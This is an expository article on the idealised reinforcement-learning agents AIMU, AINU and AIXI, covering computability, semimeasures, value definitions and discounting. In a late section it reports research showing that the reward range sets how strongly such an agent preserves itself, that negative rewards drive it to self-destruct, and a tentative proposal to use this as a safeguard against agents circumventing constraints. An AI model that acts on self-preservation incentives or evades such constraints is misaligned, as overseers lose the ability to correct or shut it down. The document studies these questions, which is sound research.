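# AIMU, AINU and AIXI: optimal agents for computable, semicomputable and universal priors

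## Agents, environments and degrees of computability

AIMU, AINU and AIXI are idealised agents from the mathematical theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent acts step by step and receives numerical rewards. At every step, all three take an action with the highest expected reward, however long the calculation takes. They differ in the probabilities they use to calculate that expected reward. AIMU has the true probabilities of its environment, which a program can calculate to any accuracy. AINU covers a wider class of environments, which may stop responding and whose probabilities a program can in general only approach from below. AIXI does not know which environment it faces, so it averages over every environment in that wider class, usually giving more weight to those with short programs.

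The theory goes back to *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), in which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter combined decision theory, which covers action under known probabilities, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which covers prediction under unknown ones. He called his two models AIμ and AIξ, where μ stands for the true probabilities and ξ for the universal distribution that replaces them when they are unknown. Hutter regarded AIμ as ordinary sequential decision theory and claimed nothing new for it; his contribution was to replace μ with ξ. A footnote gives the spelling AIXI for texts without Greek letters. His 2005 book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, follows the same order, covering agents in known probabilistic environments in the chapter before the one on AIXI. In *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents,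 AIμ is the benchmark for agents that have to learn.

Leike and Hutter (2015) use the spelling AIMU, and the name AINU for the general case, in *On the Computability of AIXI*, which studies how far each agent is from being computable. They refer to the agent "known as AINU", so the name may be older than their paper.

### The interaction loop

At each step t, an agent chooses an action aₜ, and the environment then returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot. Its actions are its motor movements and the data it sends over a network, and its observations are the readings of its cameras and other sensors. The reward might come from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached some goal.

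The history is the finite sequence a₁e₁a₂e₂… of actions and percepts exchanged so far between the agent and the environment. A policy is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history, including histories that the policy would never produce. Policies may choose actions at random, but the three agents do not need to. Every environment in the theory has a deterministic optimal policy if there are finitely many actions and percepts, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and future rewards are suitably weighted.

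An environment ν gives, for every history and every next action, the probabilities of the next percept. Multiplying these step by step yields the probability of a whole run of percepts:

ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = ν(e₁ | a₁) · ν(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) · … · ν(eₜ | a₁e₁…aₜ₋₁eₜ₋₁aₜ)

The double bar separates the percepts, which have probabilities, from the actions, which are inputs and have none. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a small example in which the agent can play 0 or 1 and the percept is a reward equal to the action. After action 0 the reward is 0 with probability 1, and after action 1 it is 1 with probability 1. These probabilities sum to 2 over both actions, so the environment is not a probability distribution over actions and percepts together. It becomes one only when a policy supplies the probabilities of the actions.

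Environments must be chronological, meaning that percepts may depend on past actions but never on later ones. The theory assumes little else about them. Most work on reinforcement learning assumes that the latest observation contains everything relevant to the future (the Markov property), so an agent can return to a state and try something else there. Here the state is the whole history, which only grows, so no state ever recurs. Hutter accepted this consequence in 2000, reasoning that an assumption like the Markov property would narrow the range of problems the model covers.

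The loop includes the assumption that the agent is outside its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter compare this to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but does not suspect that the game is simulating the player. This assumption is accurate for chess or Go, but not for a robot whose processor is part of the world it acts on.

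### Discounting and the effective horizon

Over an infinite run the sum of rewards may be infinite, and then it no longer distinguishes a good policy from a mediocre one. A discount function γ removes the difficulty by giving each step t a weight γ(t) ≥ 0, with a finite total over all steps. Write Γ(t) for the weight still to come:

Γ(t) = γ(t) + γ(t+1) + γ(t+2) + …

The value of a policy after a given history is the expected weighted sum of its future rewards, divided by Γ(t), the total weight remaining. Without this division, the value of a policy that earned reward 1 at every step would shrink over time because less weight remained. Normalized values range from 0, for a policy that earns nothing, to 1, for a policy that earns reward 1 at every step in an environment that never stops responding. If no weight remains, the value is 0 by convention.

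The weight of a reward depends on the step at which it arrives, not the step at which the agent plans. The relative weight of the rewards at steps 500 and 600 therefore stays the same whenever the agent plans. A finite lifetime can be represented by equal weights up to some step m and zero afterwards. Hutter's 2000 paper used plain sums of rewards up to a horizon, and discounting became usual later.

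For a tolerance ε, such an agent has to look ahead as far as its effective horizon, which at step t is the smallest number of steps H for which Γ(t+H)/Γ(t) ≤ ε. No reward exceeds 1, so rewards beyond H steps can change the value by at most ε. Under geometric discounting, where γ(t) = γ^t for a constant γ below 1, the ratio equals γ^H, and H is the logarithm of ε to base γ, rounded up. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the effective horizon is 459 steps at every t.

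If the weights fall as 1/t² instead, the effective horizon grows with the time step t. For the same tolerance, the formula in Leike's table of discount functions gives a horizon of roughly 99t steps, so an agent that has lived for 1,000 steps has to plan about 99,000 steps ahead. In both cases the horizon at any given step is finite, so anyone who can tolerate an error of ε may replace the infinite future with a finite one.

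### Measures and semimeasures

Leave the actions aside for a moment and consider a source that emits binary digits. A function ν assigns to each finite string x the probability that the output begins with x. (This is not the probability that x turns up somewhere in the output, a point that *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) makes explicitly.) The function is a measure if the empty string has probability 1 and every string's probability equals the sum over its continuations, ν(x) = ν(x0) + ν(x1). A fair coin gives the standard example:

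- ν(empty string) = 1
- ν(0) = ν(1) = 1/2
- ν(00) = ν(01) = ν(10) = ν(11) = 1/4

A semimeasure satisfies the weaker condition ν(x) ≥ ν(x0) + ν(x1), and its value on the empty string may be anything up to 1. Every measure is thus a semimeasure. For one that is not a measure, Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give the following:

- ν(empty string) = 1
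- ν(0) = ν(1) = 1/4
- ν(00) = ν(01) = ν(10) = ν(11) = 1/8

The two one-digit strings together have probability 1/2, so half of the probability is lost at the first digit. No more is lost after that, since ν(00) + ν(01) = 1/4 = ν(0), and the same holds for all longer strings. One natural reading is that the source never outputs a digit with probability 1/2 and otherwise tosses a fair coin for each digit. Wyeth and Hutter call the gap between a string's probability and the total probability of its one-digit extensions the semimeasure loss.

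The theory is built on defective probabilities, although proper ones exist, because of the programs that generate them. Suppose a program reads coin tosses and prints digits. It may print three digits and then halt, or run forever without printing a fourth. In both cases, the probabilities of the possible continuations add up to less than the probability of the first three digits. Wyeth and Hutter point out that no algorithm can determine which programs compute measures, so a complete list of predictors that a program can go through has to include the defective ones.

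The definitions are almost the same for environments. For every history and next action, the probabilities of the possible next percepts sum to exactly 1 in a measure and to at most 1 in a semimeasure.

### What a program can report

Some quantities in this theory are incomputable, but to different degrees. We can see the differences by imagining a program that takes a string x and prints successive estimates of some number f(x), such as the probability of x.

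If f is computable, the program can print an error bound with each estimate, and the bound shrinks towards zero. Someone who needs three correct decimals can stop the program once the bound is small enough.

If f is lower semicomputable, the estimates never decrease and they converge to f(x), but without a known error bound. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes the standard case, Solomonoff's prior. This is the probability that a universal machine, one that can run every program, prints a string starting with x when its input consists of random bits. It can be estimated by running all programs in parallel and adding 2 to the power of minus the length of p each time a program p finishes printing x. After a million steps the total may be 0.3. The true value is then at least 0.3, but it could be 0.9, because some short program may still be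 working on x and there is no general way to tell a slow program from one that will never finish.

A limit computable function lacks even the one-sided guarantee. Its estimates may rise and fall, but they converge to the right answer. Leike and Hutter compare the program to an anytime algorithm, which a user can stop at any moment for a preliminary answer. That answer is close to correct if the program has run long enough, but the user can't tell whether it has.

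Dividing one lower semicomputable quantity by another can give a result that is only limit computable. To predict what will come next from what it has seen, an agent needs the quotient ν(x1)/ν(x). If the numerator and denominator are both approximated from below, the estimate of the quotient rises when the numerator's estimate increases and falls when the denominator's estimate increases, so it can move in both directions as it converges. Leike and Hutter report that the conditional probabilities of Solomonoff's prior are limit computable and provably not lower semicomputable.

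A lower semicomputable measure ν is also computable, because its probabilities over all strings of length n add up to exactly 1. As the estimates of these probabilities rise, their sum eventually exceeds 0.999. The shortfalls then total less than 0.001, so no single estimate is off by more than that. The known total thus provides the error bound that lower semicomputability alone does not. The argument fails for a semimeasure because its total is unknown. This accounts for much of the difference between AIMU and the other two agents.

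### The arithmetical hierarchy

When no program can solve a problem, mathematicians rank it by the quantifiers ("there is" and "for all") needed to state it.

A program halts on a given input exactly when there is a number of steps t such that it has stopped by step t. For any particular t, we can check this by running the program for t steps, so the statement is a single "there is" followed by a checkable condition. Problems of this form make up the level Σ⁰₁. A search for t succeeds if the program halts and goes on forever if it doesn't. The opposite statement, that the program runs forever, begins with "for all t" and belongs to Π⁰₁.

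A program halts on every input if, for all inputs, there is a number of steps by which it has stopped. This statement has two alternating quantifiers and begins with "for all", so the problem of deciding whether it is true belongs to Π⁰₂. The opposite statement, that there is an input on which, for all numbers of steps, the program is still running, belongs to Σ⁰₂. In general, a Σ⁰ₙ statement has n alternating quantifiers beginning with "there is", and a Π⁰ₙ statement has n beginning with "for all".

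A problem lies in Δ⁰ₙ if one can state it in both Σ⁰ₙ and Π⁰ₙ form. At the lowest level, a program can solve such a problem by searching for a proof of yes and a proof of no side by side, since one of the searches must end. To place a function f in the hierarchy, Leike and Hutter ask whether f(x) exceeds a given fraction q. This question is Δ⁰₁ if f is computable and Δ⁰₂ if f is limit computable. If f is lower semicomputable, the question is Σ⁰₁, because estimates that rise toward the true value will eventually pass q if that value lies above it. A problem is Σ⁰ₙ-hard if a program can translate every Σ⁰ₙ problem into it, so solving it would solve them all. Π⁰ₙ-hard is defined in the same way.

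Δ⁰₂ contains exactly the problems that a program can solve by printing an endless sequence of "yes" or "no" guesses that eventually settles on the correct answer. For such a program, the correct answer is yes exactly if all guesses after some point are "yes", which is a Σ⁰₂ statement. It is also yes exactly if every point is followed by a later guess of "yes", which is a Π⁰₂ statement, so the problem lies in Δ⁰₂. The converse is a standard theorem. For the halting problem, the guessing program prints "no" until the given program stops, and "yes" from then on. Its guesses change at most once, but there is no general way to tell during a run of "no" whether the change is still to come.

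This method cannot decide whether a program halts on every input. Suppose a program G could, so that its guesses about any program eventually settle on the correct answer. We can then write a program d that, on input n, goes through G's guesses about d from the n-th onwards and halts at the first "no", since a standard construction lets a program refer to its own text. If the guesses settle on "no", then d finds a "no" from every starting point and halts on every input, so "no" was wrong. If they settle on "yes", then there are no more "no" guesses after some point, and d runs forever on every input beyond it, so "yes" was wrong. Therefore G cannot exist, however much time it is allowed.

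Higher levels require a machine with an oracle, an imaginary component that answers questions such as whether a program halts. Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit computable, since otherwise no real algorithm can approximate it and it is of little practical use. This requirement is modest, so failing it is a serious flaw. A limit computable agent may need an absurd amount of time before its choices are any good, and nothing indicates when they are still bad.

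### How the three agents contain one another

In Leike and Hutter's papers, AINU is an optimal policy for an environment ν, where ν may be any lower semicomputable chronological semimeasure. An environment can have more than one optimal policy, because two actions can tie for the highest value after some history. AINU is therefore a family of agents, with one or more members for each ν.

AIMU belongs to the AINU family because every measure is also a semimeasure. AIXI belongs to it too, because the mixture ξ is itself a lower semicomputable semimeasure and AIXI is AINU with ξ in place of ν. But AIXI is not a case of AIMU, because ξ is not a measure. As Hutter explained in 2000, some of the programs behind ξ produce some output and then nothing more. Every environment has positive weight in the mixture, so the probability lost by these programs is also missing from ξ, and the measures in the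 mixture cannot make up for it.

These relations determine which results carry over from one agent to another. If every AINU is at most a given number of levels from computable, then so is AIXI, and Leike and Hutter obtain their upper bounds for AIXI this way. But a proof that one particular ν leads to a very hard problem does not show that ξ does, so AIXI needs its own proof. Arguments that require probabilities to add up to 1, such as the argument that a lower semicomputable measure is computable, apply only to AIMU.

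## AIMU: the best policy when the environment is known

AIMU is an optimal policy for an environment μ that is a computable measure. Finding such a policy is a planning problem, which Leike distinguishes from reinforcement learning. In planning, the best policy is mathematically clear, and the difficulty is finding a good one with limited computation. In reinforcement learning, the agent also has to learn what its environment is like. Hutter remarked in 2000 that complete knowledge of a deterministic environment makes everything trivial; a probabilistic μ requires slightly more work.

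### The recursive equation

Suppose that the agent has reached step t with history h. The value of a policy π is

V^π(h) = E[γ(t)rₜ + γ(t+1)rₜ₊₁ + … | h] / Γ(t)

where E is the average over everything that may happen from here on, using the probabilities in μ for the percepts and the policy π for the actions.

We can split off the first reward. If π takes action a and the percept e brings reward r, the agent is at step t+1 with history hae. By the definition of value, the expected weighted sum of the rewards still to come is then Γ(t+1) · V^π(hae). Averaging over the possible percepts gives the recursive equation, also known as the Bellman equation:

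V^π(h) = Σₑ μ(e | ha) · [γ(t)r + Γ(t+1)V^π(hae)] / Γ(t)

Under geometric discounting with constant γ, the fraction simplifies to (1−γ)r + γV^π(hae). With γ = 0.9, the next reward has weight 0.1 and the value of everything after it has weight 0.9.

To get the best value instead of the value of a given π, note that a policy sets its action separately for each history. The best continuation after one percept therefore never restricts the choice after another. The agent can assume optimal play after every percept, which leaves only the current action to choose:

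V*(h) = maxₐ Σₑ μ(e | ha) · [γ(t)r + Γ(t+1)V*(hae)] / Γ(t)

AIMU takes an action that attains this maximum.

### An example with two levers

Suppose an agent has two levers and must keep pulling the one it pulls first. Rewards are discounted geometrically with γ = 0.9. The safe lever gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. The risky lever gives 0 at the first step and then either 1 forever, with probability 0.6, or 0 forever.

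The safe lever has the value 0.1 · 0.5 + 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.5. If the agent pulls the risky lever, then after the first step it gets reward 1 forever (value 1) with probability 0.6 and nothing (value 0) with probability 0.4, so the expected value from that point is 0.6. Including the first step, the risky lever has the value 0.1 · 0 + 0.9 · 0.6 = 0.54, so AIMU chooses it.

If the probability of success is p, the risky lever is worth 0.9p. The levers tie at p = 5/9 (about 0.556), where both are worth 0.5 and AIMU may pull either. The choice also depends on the discount. With p = 0.6 but γ = 0.8, the risky lever is worth only 0.48, so AIMU pulls the safe one. An AIMU agent is therefore optimal for a particular μ and a particular discount function.

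### Expectimax

The equation for V* refers to V* at the next step. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) first resolves this for an agent with a finite lifetime m. After step m there is nothing left to earn, so the value is 0. From there one can calculate the values at step m, then those at step m−1, and so on back to the present. Writing out all the steps at once gives the expectimax formula:

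V*(h) = 1/Γ(t) · max(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [γ(t)rₜ + … + γ(m)rₘ] · μ(eₜ…eₘ | h, aₜ…aₘ)

Here max(aₜ) takes the highest result over all actions at step t, and Σ(eₜ) adds up the results over all percepts. For an agent with an infinite future, V* is the limit of this expression as m grows. Leike and Hutter describe expectimax as the natural adaptation of minimax search, the standard method for games such as chess. Expectimax averages over the environment's possible responses instead of assuming an opponent's best reply.

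The maxima and sums have to alternate in the order in which actions and percepts occur. Suppose that the environment shows the agent the result of a fair coin toss and then gives a reward of 1 if the agent's next action matches the result. An agent that chooses this action after seeing the result can get the reward every time. If we moved both maxima to the front, the agent would have to choose both actions before seeing the result, and the formula would give an expected reward of 1/2.

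The agent also needs to look far enough ahead. In Hutter's example, each step is a move in a series of chess games, and the only reward is a 1 at the end of each game the agent wins. An agent that maximized only its next reward would see no difference between most moves. An agent with a horizon much longer than a typical game tries to win as many games as it can, as quickly as it can.

Finding the best action can take an enormous amount of computation. With γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.01, the effective horizon is 44 steps. Even with two actions and two percepts, there are 4⁴⁴ possible futures of that length, or about 3 × 10²⁶. Hutter had much richer interactions in mind, with video images as percepts and about 2^65,536 combinations of action and percept at each step. The calculation is easier if, for example, μ consists of independent episodes, such as separate games of chess. The best action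 then depends only on the current episode, so the agent need not look beyond its end.

### Why an optimal policy exists

With a finite lifetime, every maximum in the formula is over finitely many numbers, so a best policy must exist. With an infinite lifetime, there are infinitely many policies, and there may be no best one. Wyeth and Hutter give an example without discounting. At each step the agent plays 0 or 1, and its only reward is 1 − 1/t, where t is the step at which it first plays 1. Waiting one more step to play 1 always earns more, but never playing 1 earns nothing, so no policy is best.

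Discounting removes the problem. If the reward at step t has weight 0.9^t, the weighted reward is 0.9^t · (1 − 1/t), which is highest at t = 4, so the optimal agent plays 0 three times and then 1.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove in *Time Consistent Discounting* that an optimal policy exists in general. They treat two policies as close if they first differ at a late step. With finitely many actions and percepts, there are only finitely many ways to act up to any step. So in a sequence of policies whose values approach the best possible value, infinitely many must act alike at step 1, infinitely many of those must also act alike at step 2, and so on. These agreements define a limit policy, which is optimal.

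Two policies that agree up to step t can differ in value only through later rewards. If rewards are bounded and the discount factors have a finite sum, the contribution of those later rewards to the value shrinks to zero as t grows. The values of the policies in the sequence therefore converge to the value of the limit policy, so the limit policy attains the best possible value.

Each assumption is needed. If the agent had infinitely many actions and action n gave reward 1 − 1/n, no action would be best even for a single step, although for any ε > 0 some action would come within ε of the supremum of 1. Unbounded rewards can make the discounted sum infinite. If the discount has no finite total, even ε-optimal policies may not exist unless expected future rewards shrink towards zero.

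### What AIMU guarantees

By definition, no policy has a higher μ-expected discounted reward than AIMU after any history. This includes histories that AIMU would never have produced, such as one in which another agent chose the first thousand actions badly.

Leike points out that a policy with the best possible value at the start also acts optimally after every history it can reach. A policy that is only within ε of the best value at the start can still act badly later. With γ = 0.9, for example, the rewards after step 44 carry less than one per cent of the total weight, so a policy could play perfectly for 44 steps and as badly as possible from then on, and still be within 0.01 of the optimum at the start. The definition of an ε-optimal policy therefore requires it to be within ε of the optimum after every history.

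The guarantee also relies on discount weights that stay fixed as the agent gets older. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that cares only about the current reward and the next one. It can move right or up, and the reward for moving up increases with every move to the right. At first it plans to move right once and then up, for a reward of 2/3. At the second step, it prefers to move right again and go up later for a larger reward. It keeps delaying in this way forever and earns nothing. They prove that an agent avoids such changes of plan in every environment if and only if its weights at each later step are a constant multiple of the original ones, as AIMU's are.

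AIMU maximizes expected reward, but this does not guarantee a high reward in any particular run. In 40 per cent of runs the risky lever gives no reward, whereas the safe lever would have given 0.5 at every step.

### Known probabilities and unknown facts

Hutter allows two readings of μ and shows that both lead to the same actions. The environment may be random, or it may be deterministic while μ describes the agent's uncertainty about which deterministic environment it is in. On the second reading, the risky lever was good or bad from the start, and 0.6 is the probability that it is good.

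AIMU knows μ, but it can still learn facts to which μ assigns only probabilities. Suppose the agent may now switch levers at any step. If it pulls the risky lever twice, the second reward reveals whether the lever is good, and the agent can return to the safe one if it isn't. The value of starting with the risky lever rises from 0.54 to 0.9 · (0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · 0.9 · 0.5) = 0.702. The formula has no separate term for exploration, but the agent still gives up earlier reward for information whenever it expects to gain more reward later as a result.

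An agent that knew in advance whether the lever was good would achieve a higher value on average, 0.6 · 0.9 + 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.74. Leike proves that, in general, the optimal value in a weighted mixture of environments is never higher than the weighted average of the optimal values in the separate environments.

If μ is wrong, AIMU's guarantee does not apply to the rewards the agent will actually get. In the version where the first pull is final, an agent that calculates with 0.6 when the true probability is 0.3 pulls the risky lever, which is really worth 0.27, and gives up the 0.5 it could have had. If it met a long row of such levers, independent under μ, it would make the same mistake at every one, because the next lever's probability under μ would still be 0.6 however many had failed.

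Small errors in μ do less harm. Leike shows that a policy's values in two environments differ by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two environments under that policy. For the risky lever this distance is 0.3, and the two values, 0.54 and 0.27, differ by slightly less. But the distance is measured over whole futures, so small errors at each step can add up to a large one over a long horizon.

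### AIMU as a benchmark

Few agents will know the true μ, so AIMU is mainly useful as a standard for agents that don't. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* describes the ideal learning agent as one that eventually performs as well as the optimal agent that knows the environment in advance. *The New AI* uses the same comparison and calls the informed policy infeasible. The shortfall of a learner that follows policy π after history h is V*(h) − V^π(h), with both values calculated from the true μ. A researcher who built the test environment can calculate this shortfall, but the learner can't.

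No learner can match AIMU from the first step in every environment. For example, a risky lever might succeed with probability 0.6 in one environment and 0.3 in another. AIMU pulls the risky lever in the first and the safe lever in the second. A learner starts with the same empty history in both, so it has to choose the same way. Pulling the safe lever loses 0.04 in the first environment, and pulling the risky one loses 0.23 in the second. A more reasonable question is whether the learner's shortfall disappears over time.

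Even then, a shortfall of zero can be misleading, because the comparison starts from the learner's own history. Once a learner is stuck with a risky lever that gives no reward, the learner's value is 0. AIMU could do no better from there, so the shortfall is also 0. Regret compares the learner's total reward with that of the optimal policy from the start, so it includes the reward lost through the first pull.

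### Computable and lower semicomputable measures

Leike and Hutter define AIMU for lower semicomputable measures, while Leike's thesis defines it for computable ones. The two definitions cover the same environments. Every computable measure is lower semicomputable, because a program can subtract the error bound from each estimate and print the highest result so far.

The converse holds, as it does for strings of digits, because the known total provides the error bound. For an environment, this total is the sum over all sequences of t percepts that can follow a fixed sequence of t actions.

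If the discount function is also computable, a program can calculate the optimal value to any accuracy and follow an ε-optimal policy. However, an exactly optimal policy is in general only limit computable, because of ties like the one at 5/9.

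## AINU: environments that may stop responding

AIMU's environment always returns a percept, but a program used as an environment may not. Suppose an environment gives reward 1 immediately after action β. After action α, it first runs another program p and gives reward 1 only if p halts. If p runs forever, an agent that took α waits for a percept that never comes. A general test for whether environments respond would therefore determine whether p halts, which no algorithm can do for every p.

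### Why the class includes semimeasures

We might still hope to keep only the environments that always respond, but no program can produce a complete list of them.

The reason can be seen in a simpler case without actions. Suppose a program could list all computable measures on binary sequences. Weighting the first measure by 1/2, the second by 1/4, and so on gives a sum that is also a computable measure. We can then compute a sequence digit by digit, each time choosing a digit to which the weighted sum gives a conditional probability below 2/3. (One of the two digits always has probability 1/2 or less, so good enough estimates will find a suitable one.) The weighted sum then gives the first n digits a probability of at most (2/3)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. But the measure that assigns probability 1 to this sequence is computable, so it must be on the list, say in place k. The weighted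 sum must therefore give the first n digits a probability of at least 2⁻ᵏ for every n, which is a contradiction, so no such program exists. Leike and Hutter use nearly the same construction to prove that Solomonoff's prior is not computable.

This argument doesn't apply to semimeasures. Every program that reads coin tosses and prints digits defines a lower semicomputable semimeasure, so a list of programs is also a list of semimeasures, and there is no need to check which programs keep printing. The weighted sum can now only be approximated from below. Its conditional probabilities are no longer computable, so they can't be used to compute the troublesome sequence.

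### The class and the agent

Leike and Hutter call the environments in the resulting class lower semicomputable chronological conditional semimeasures. "Conditional" means that ν takes the actions as inputs, not that it specifies conditional probabilities. Lower semicomputability applies to ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ), the probability of a whole run of percepts. They also consider requiring it of the next percept's probability instead. That would not change how hard AINU is to compute, but a weighted sum of all such environments would no longer be lower semicomputable, which matters for AIXI.

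AINU for an environment ν in this class is a policy π for which V^π(h) = V*(h) after every history h, with both values calculated from ν. Such a policy exists under the same assumptions as for AIMU, by the same proof.

For a semimeasure, however, we have to decide what V counts when the percepts stop.

### Recursive and iterative value

Suppose the agent is at step t with history h and follows policy π. The recursive value is

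V^π(h) = 1/Γ(t) · Σₖ Σ(eₜ…eₖ) γ(k)rₖ · ν(eₜ…eₖ | h, aₜ…aₖ)

where k runs from t to infinity. The iterative value, which Hutter used for infinite horizons in his 2005 book, is

W^π(h) = 1/Γ(t) · lim(m→∞) Σ(eₜ…eₘ) [γ(t)rₜ + … + γ(m)rₘ] · ν(eₜ…eₘ | h, aₜ…aₘ)

(In their 2015 paper, Leike and Hutter use the letters V and W the other way round.)

V weights the reward at step k by the probability that the run reaches step k with those percepts, while W weights it by the probability that the run reaches step m, as m goes to infinity. A reward at step 3 therefore adds nothing to W if the environment stops at step 10. For a measure, V and W are equal because every run continues with probability 1, so the expectimax formula for AIMU, which has the iterative form, is correct.

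Leike and Hutter use a small example to show how much the recursive and iterative values can differ. At the first step the agent chooses between α and β. Action α gives reward 1, and then the environment ends. Action β gives a small reward ε, and the environment continues forever with reward 0. With geometric discounting and γ = 0.9, the recursive values are 0.1 for α and 0.1ε for β, so AINU takes α. The iterative value of α is 0, because no run that starts with α goes on forever. The iterative value of β is 0.1ε, so an agent that maximizes iterative value takes β. Because ε can be arbitrarily small, such an agent can lose almost all of the available reward.

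The environment need not end for certain. Take the two levers again, with γ = 0.9 and a first pull that is final. The safe lever pays 0.5 at every step, and its environment never stops. The risky lever pays 0 at the first step and 1 at every later step, but the environment survives each of those later steps only with probability 0.95. Let X be the recursive value of the risky lever after its first step. Then

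X = 0.95 · (0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · X)

so X = 0.095/0.145, or about 0.655. The lever is worth 0.9 · 0.655 = 0.59 at the start, which is more than 0.5, and AINU pulls it. The chance of ending works like extra discounting, with 0.9 · 0.95 = 0.855 in place of 0.9.

The iterative value of the risky lever is 0. The iterative sum up to step m is 0.95^(m−1) · (0.9 − 0.9^m), which rises to about 0.35 at m = 12 and then falls towards 0, whereas the recursive sum only rises. This difference is also why the iterative agents are higher in the arithmetical hierarchy. The iterative value of this lever would be 0 for any survival probability below 1 and would jump to 0.9 at 1. The recursive value changes smoothly with the survival probability and crosses 0.5 at about 0.926.

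The iterative value leaves out the runs that end, without increasing the weight of those that remain. Leike and Hutter describe this as conditioning on surviving forever, but conditioning in the usual sense would also divide by the probability of survival.

The iterative value can also lead an agent to abandon its own plans. Suppose step 1 carries 0.1 of the total discount weight and gives reward 1 whatever the agent does. At step 2 the agent must choose permanently between a safe option that gives 0.5 per step and a gamble. With probability 0.52 the gamble gives 1 per step forever; otherwise the environment ends before the next percept. At step 2 the gamble has iterative value 0.52, against 0.5 for the safe option. At step 1 the plan to gamble is also worth 0.52, because the first reward counts only if the environment survives, but the safe plan is worth 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.55. So the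 agent plans to refuse the gamble and then accepts it, although its discount weights never change. No policy is optimal by the iterative value at both steps. The gamble has the higher recursive value at both steps, with 0.568 against 0.55 at step 1.

### Missing probability as death

Leike and Hutter say informally that the environment "ended" when no percept arrives, and leave open whether it is reasonable to give this a positive probability. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose interpreting the missing probability as the probability that the agent dies. An agent in this theory is a rule that maps histories to actions, and every history after the start ends in a percept. Without a new percept, the agent takes no further action and the interaction ends. This interpretation can represent any sequence of death probabilities,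 because there is always a semimeasure that loses exactly those amounts.

They compare this with a more familiar way to represent death, a state that the agent cannot leave and that gives the same percept forever. From any environment ν they construct a second environment ν′ as follows:

- ν′ has one additional percept, the death percept, with reward 0.
- All other percepts keep their probabilities.
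- The death percept receives whatever probability was missing.
- Once the death percept has occurred, it occurs at every later step with probability 1.

Every policy has the same recursive value in ν and ν′, because the value is a sum of rewards multiplied by probabilities and the new terms all have reward 0. The original risky lever gave reward 1 forever with probability 0.6 and reward 0 forever with probability 0.4. Its value would still be 0.54 if the environment ended instead of giving reward 0 forever.

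AIMU requires a computable measure. Although ν′ is a measure, it is not computable if ν is not, so AINU cannot in general be treated as AIMU in a slightly larger environment. The probability of the death percept is 1 minus a sum that a program can only approximate from below, so the program can approximate this probability only from above, with no error bound.

Martin and colleagues prove that an agent with non-negative rewards never takes an action that is certain to bring no percept if some other action has a value above 0. They call this agent AIμ, but they let μ be a semimeasure, which makes it AINU. The theorem covers only deaths that are certain and immediate. AINU still pulls the risky lever and accepts a 5 per cent chance of ending at every step. In Leike and Hutter's example, it takes an action that ends the environment one step later, because it receives the reward before the environment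 ends.

Under the death reading, an agent that is unsure how dangerous its environment is grows more confident of its safety the longer it survives. Suppose it gives equal weight to the lever with survival probability 0.95 and to a lever with the same rewards that never ends. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous lever by 0.95. After 50 steps the odds are about 1 to 13, and the agent puts its risk at the next step at 0.4 per cent, even if the true risk is still 5 per cent. Only the agent's death could count as evidence for the dangerous lever, and after that it can't learn anything. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect. They prove that, for AIXI in a computable environment, the estimated probability of death along the agent's own history goes to zero, whatever the true risk.

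This may not hold for actions the agent avoids. In their example, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. An agent that never jumps sees the same percepts whether or not the jump is deadly, so its experience gives no evidence that the jump is harmless.

### Adding a constant to every reward

In an environment that is a measure, adding a constant c to every reward raises the normalized value of every policy by c. Multiplying every reward by a positive number multiplies every value by the same number. So neither operation changes which policy is best.

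In a semimeasure, the agent receives the added constant c only while the environment responds. A policy's recursive value therefore rises by c · S, where S is the expected share of the discount weight that falls on steps with a percept. S is 1 for the safe lever and 0.1/(1 − 0.855), or about 0.69, for the risky lever. Adding a constant thus favours the policy under which the environment keeps responding longer.

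Halving every reward and then adding 0.5 shows this while keeping the rewards between 0 and 1. The safe lever now gives a reward of 0.75 per step and has a value of 0.75. The risky lever gives 0.5 at first and 1 afterwards, and its value is 0.295 + 0.5 · 0.69 = 0.64. AINU preferred the risky lever before and now prefers the safe one, although the probabilities and the order of the rewards are the same.

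If we subtract 1 from all rewards instead, they lie between −1 and 0. The end of the environment still counts as 0, so it changes from the worst outcome to the best. Martin and colleagues prove that if all rewards are negative and some action leads to certain immediate death, the agent takes such an action. They conclude that the range of the rewards in effect determines how strongly the agent tries to preserve itself. The end of the environment always has reward 0, even though the environment's description doesn't specify this. A designer who wants a different reward has to add a death state and choose its reward.

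They tentatively suggest using this as a safeguard. An agent with negative rewards would have an incentive to destroy itself once it could, and its designers would not have to specify a forbidden condition that the agent might circumvent. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk and that a relatively safe way for it to self-destruct would be hard to design. The suggestion also depends on the missing probability in the agent's model matching its actual destruction.

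It is doubtful that the lost probability matches the agent's chance of death. If a robot is crushed, a program that models its surroundings may go on printing percepts, with a black camera image and reward 0 at every step, so no probability is lost. A different program may enter an endless loop while the robot is in no danger. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that lost probability and the chance of death tend to coincide.

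### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter propose that when a program stops printing, it has only stopped making predictions and the world goes on. The missing probability then belongs to some continuation of the history, but ν doesn't specify which one.

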